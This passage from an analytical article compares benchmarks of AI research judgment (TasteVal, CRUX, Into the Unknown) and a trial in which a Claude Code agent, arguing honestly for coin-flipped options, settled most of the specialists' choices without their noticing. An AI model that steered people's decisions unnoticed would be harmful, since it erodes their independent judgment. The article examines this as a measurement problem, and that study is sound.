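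The experts also couldn't look at the code or run a quick check themselves, as many researchers would. To test whether this arrangement held back Opus 4.8, Jaffe and Sherburn let it do its own coding and found almost no difference. They don't report testing this with people.

A lab could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times for the price of one expert attempt and keep the best result. But each attempt uses up to 40 GPU-hours whether the model or an expert directs it, so the price comparison overstates the model's advantage if chips are the bottleneck.

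### Open research questions instead of metrics

CRUX, a project led mainly by researchers at Princeton University, ran a test without a metric to optimize. The project's paper, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, calls the method a shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a paper that isn't yet public, and that paper's authors grade the agent's work as if they were reviewing for a conference.

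CRUX used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about how the personas of language models are structured and how far developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when the kind of data given to a tabular model has changed. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, compute for experiments and access to the open web.

The researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. However, the literature reviews impressed them, and the agents debugged their own equipment and ran hundreds of experiments. The agents' early hypotheses also resembled the ones the researchers had started with.

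The agents tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them within ten hours when the ideas ran into difficulty. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, several detection signals failed, and the agent concluded that no such signal could work, which co-author Viet Nguyen called a "proof by example" fallacy.

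The agents also had models review their drafts. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking the work. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When CRUX repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software, that agent spent its whole budget in about two days but made most of the same mistakes.

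TasteVal and CRUX both tested Opus 4.8. Its compute multiplier on TasteVal was 0.84, so it was nearly as efficient as the best of three experts at improving a given metric. In CRUX's test, it failed to turn two research questions into acceptable papers. This supports Hadfield-Menell's objection, although the papers also lost marks for poor writing, which has little to do with choosing experiments. Opus 5.5 is nearly three times as efficient as Opus 4.8 by TasteVal's measure, but CRUX has not yet published a test of it.

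Graders who spent months on a question may favor their own route to the answer and could mark down an agent that took a sound but different one. They also knew that a machine had written the papers. I doubt that bias decided the outcome here, because the scores were so low and the models made many of the same criticisms in their own reviews. It would matter much more for a paper near the borderline. The CRUX core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have influenced how they read the logs.

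CRUX covered only two projects and had no human control group. The authors had worked on their questions for far longer than six days, and a capable researcher new to the topic might also have failed to write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in that time. CRUX therefore shows that these agents fell short of a professional standard, but it doesn't show that experts would have done better under the same conditions. CRUX could test this by giving the same question and budget to a few outside researchers and having other specialists grade all the papers without knowing who wrote them.

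In *Into the Unknown* (2026), another benchmark built on open scientific problems, the original author specifies grading criteria, which are then broken down into detailed questions. This leaves graders less room to rationalize a dislike of the result, but the criteria can still reflect the author's approach. Because the author also supplies the direction to pursue, the benchmark tests whether an agent can carry out a promising idea, not whether it can choose one.

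### When the human choice came from an AI

TasteVal barred its experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. Most researchers at AI companies now work with AI agents, so a "human" choice taken from their records may largely reflect an agent's advice.

The trial in which analysts followed their AI agent 86% of the time shows how large this effect can be. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal analysis work with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end an advice program for farms. Along the way, the specialists made four choices on which competent analysts could differ, including whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs (all four are listed in Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

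For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favor. The agent made an honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know about the coin. If they had ignored the agent, their choices would have matched the coin half the time. A match rate of 86% would result if the agent settled 72% of the choices and the analysts' own preferences settled the other 28%, half of which would match by chance.

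Few analysts seemed aware of this. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Asking researchers whether a past decision was their own is therefore not a reliable way to remove AI-influenced decisions from a human baseline.

Many analysts may not have had a view to begin with. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. But when analysts had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

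Both options in this trial were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. Working with it also seems to have improved the analyses. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. But the analysts' choices no longer show what they would have done by themselves, which is a problem for a test of research judgment.

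AI assistance can distort the human baseline in either direction. Suppose researchers working alone pick the better of two directions 70% of the time, and their AI assistant does so 60% of the time. If the assistant makes 72% of their decisions, their recorded choices will be right only about 63% of the time. A new model that is right 66% of the time will beat this "human" baseline, even though it chooses worse than the researchers would unaided. If the assistant is instead right 80% of the time, the recorded choices will be right about 77% of the time, which overstates the researchers' own ability.

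Anthropic's next-step study is open to this distortion because the researchers made their choices during sessions with Claude Code. Anthropic could check for it by separating the directions the researchers proposed from those Claude proposed. The trial suggests that this check would still miss some of Claude's influence, because a direction the researcher proposes can come from an argument Claude made earlier in the session.

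The 72% is probably too high for ordinary research. The trial's agent had instructions to argue for one side, the analysts were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of analysis experience. A researcher who has spent years on a problem would presumably be harder to sway. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), in which 20 professionals did the same data science assignment with an AI agent, offers some support for this. Those who delegated more finished more of the assignment but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often slowed down to check the agent's work.

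However, checking for errors won't flag a defensible option, because it contains none. Agents also have strong preferences without any instructions. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91% of its runs. If a lab's researchers all use the same agent, their decisions may look like the independent judgment of many experts when they mostly reflect one model's preferences.

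A lab that wants an unaided baseline should have researchers record their choice before they consult an agent. TasteVal is stricter. It bans AI help and uses a monitor to keep advice out of the coding agent's reports.

But a lab deciding whether to let AI choose its experiments needs to compare Opus 5.5 working alone with experts who use Opus 5.5, because its researchers will go on using AI if they keep making the choices. TasteVal didn't test experts working with the model. Adding a third group, made up of experts who could consult it, would show whether they improve on its choices, merely approve them, or make them worse.
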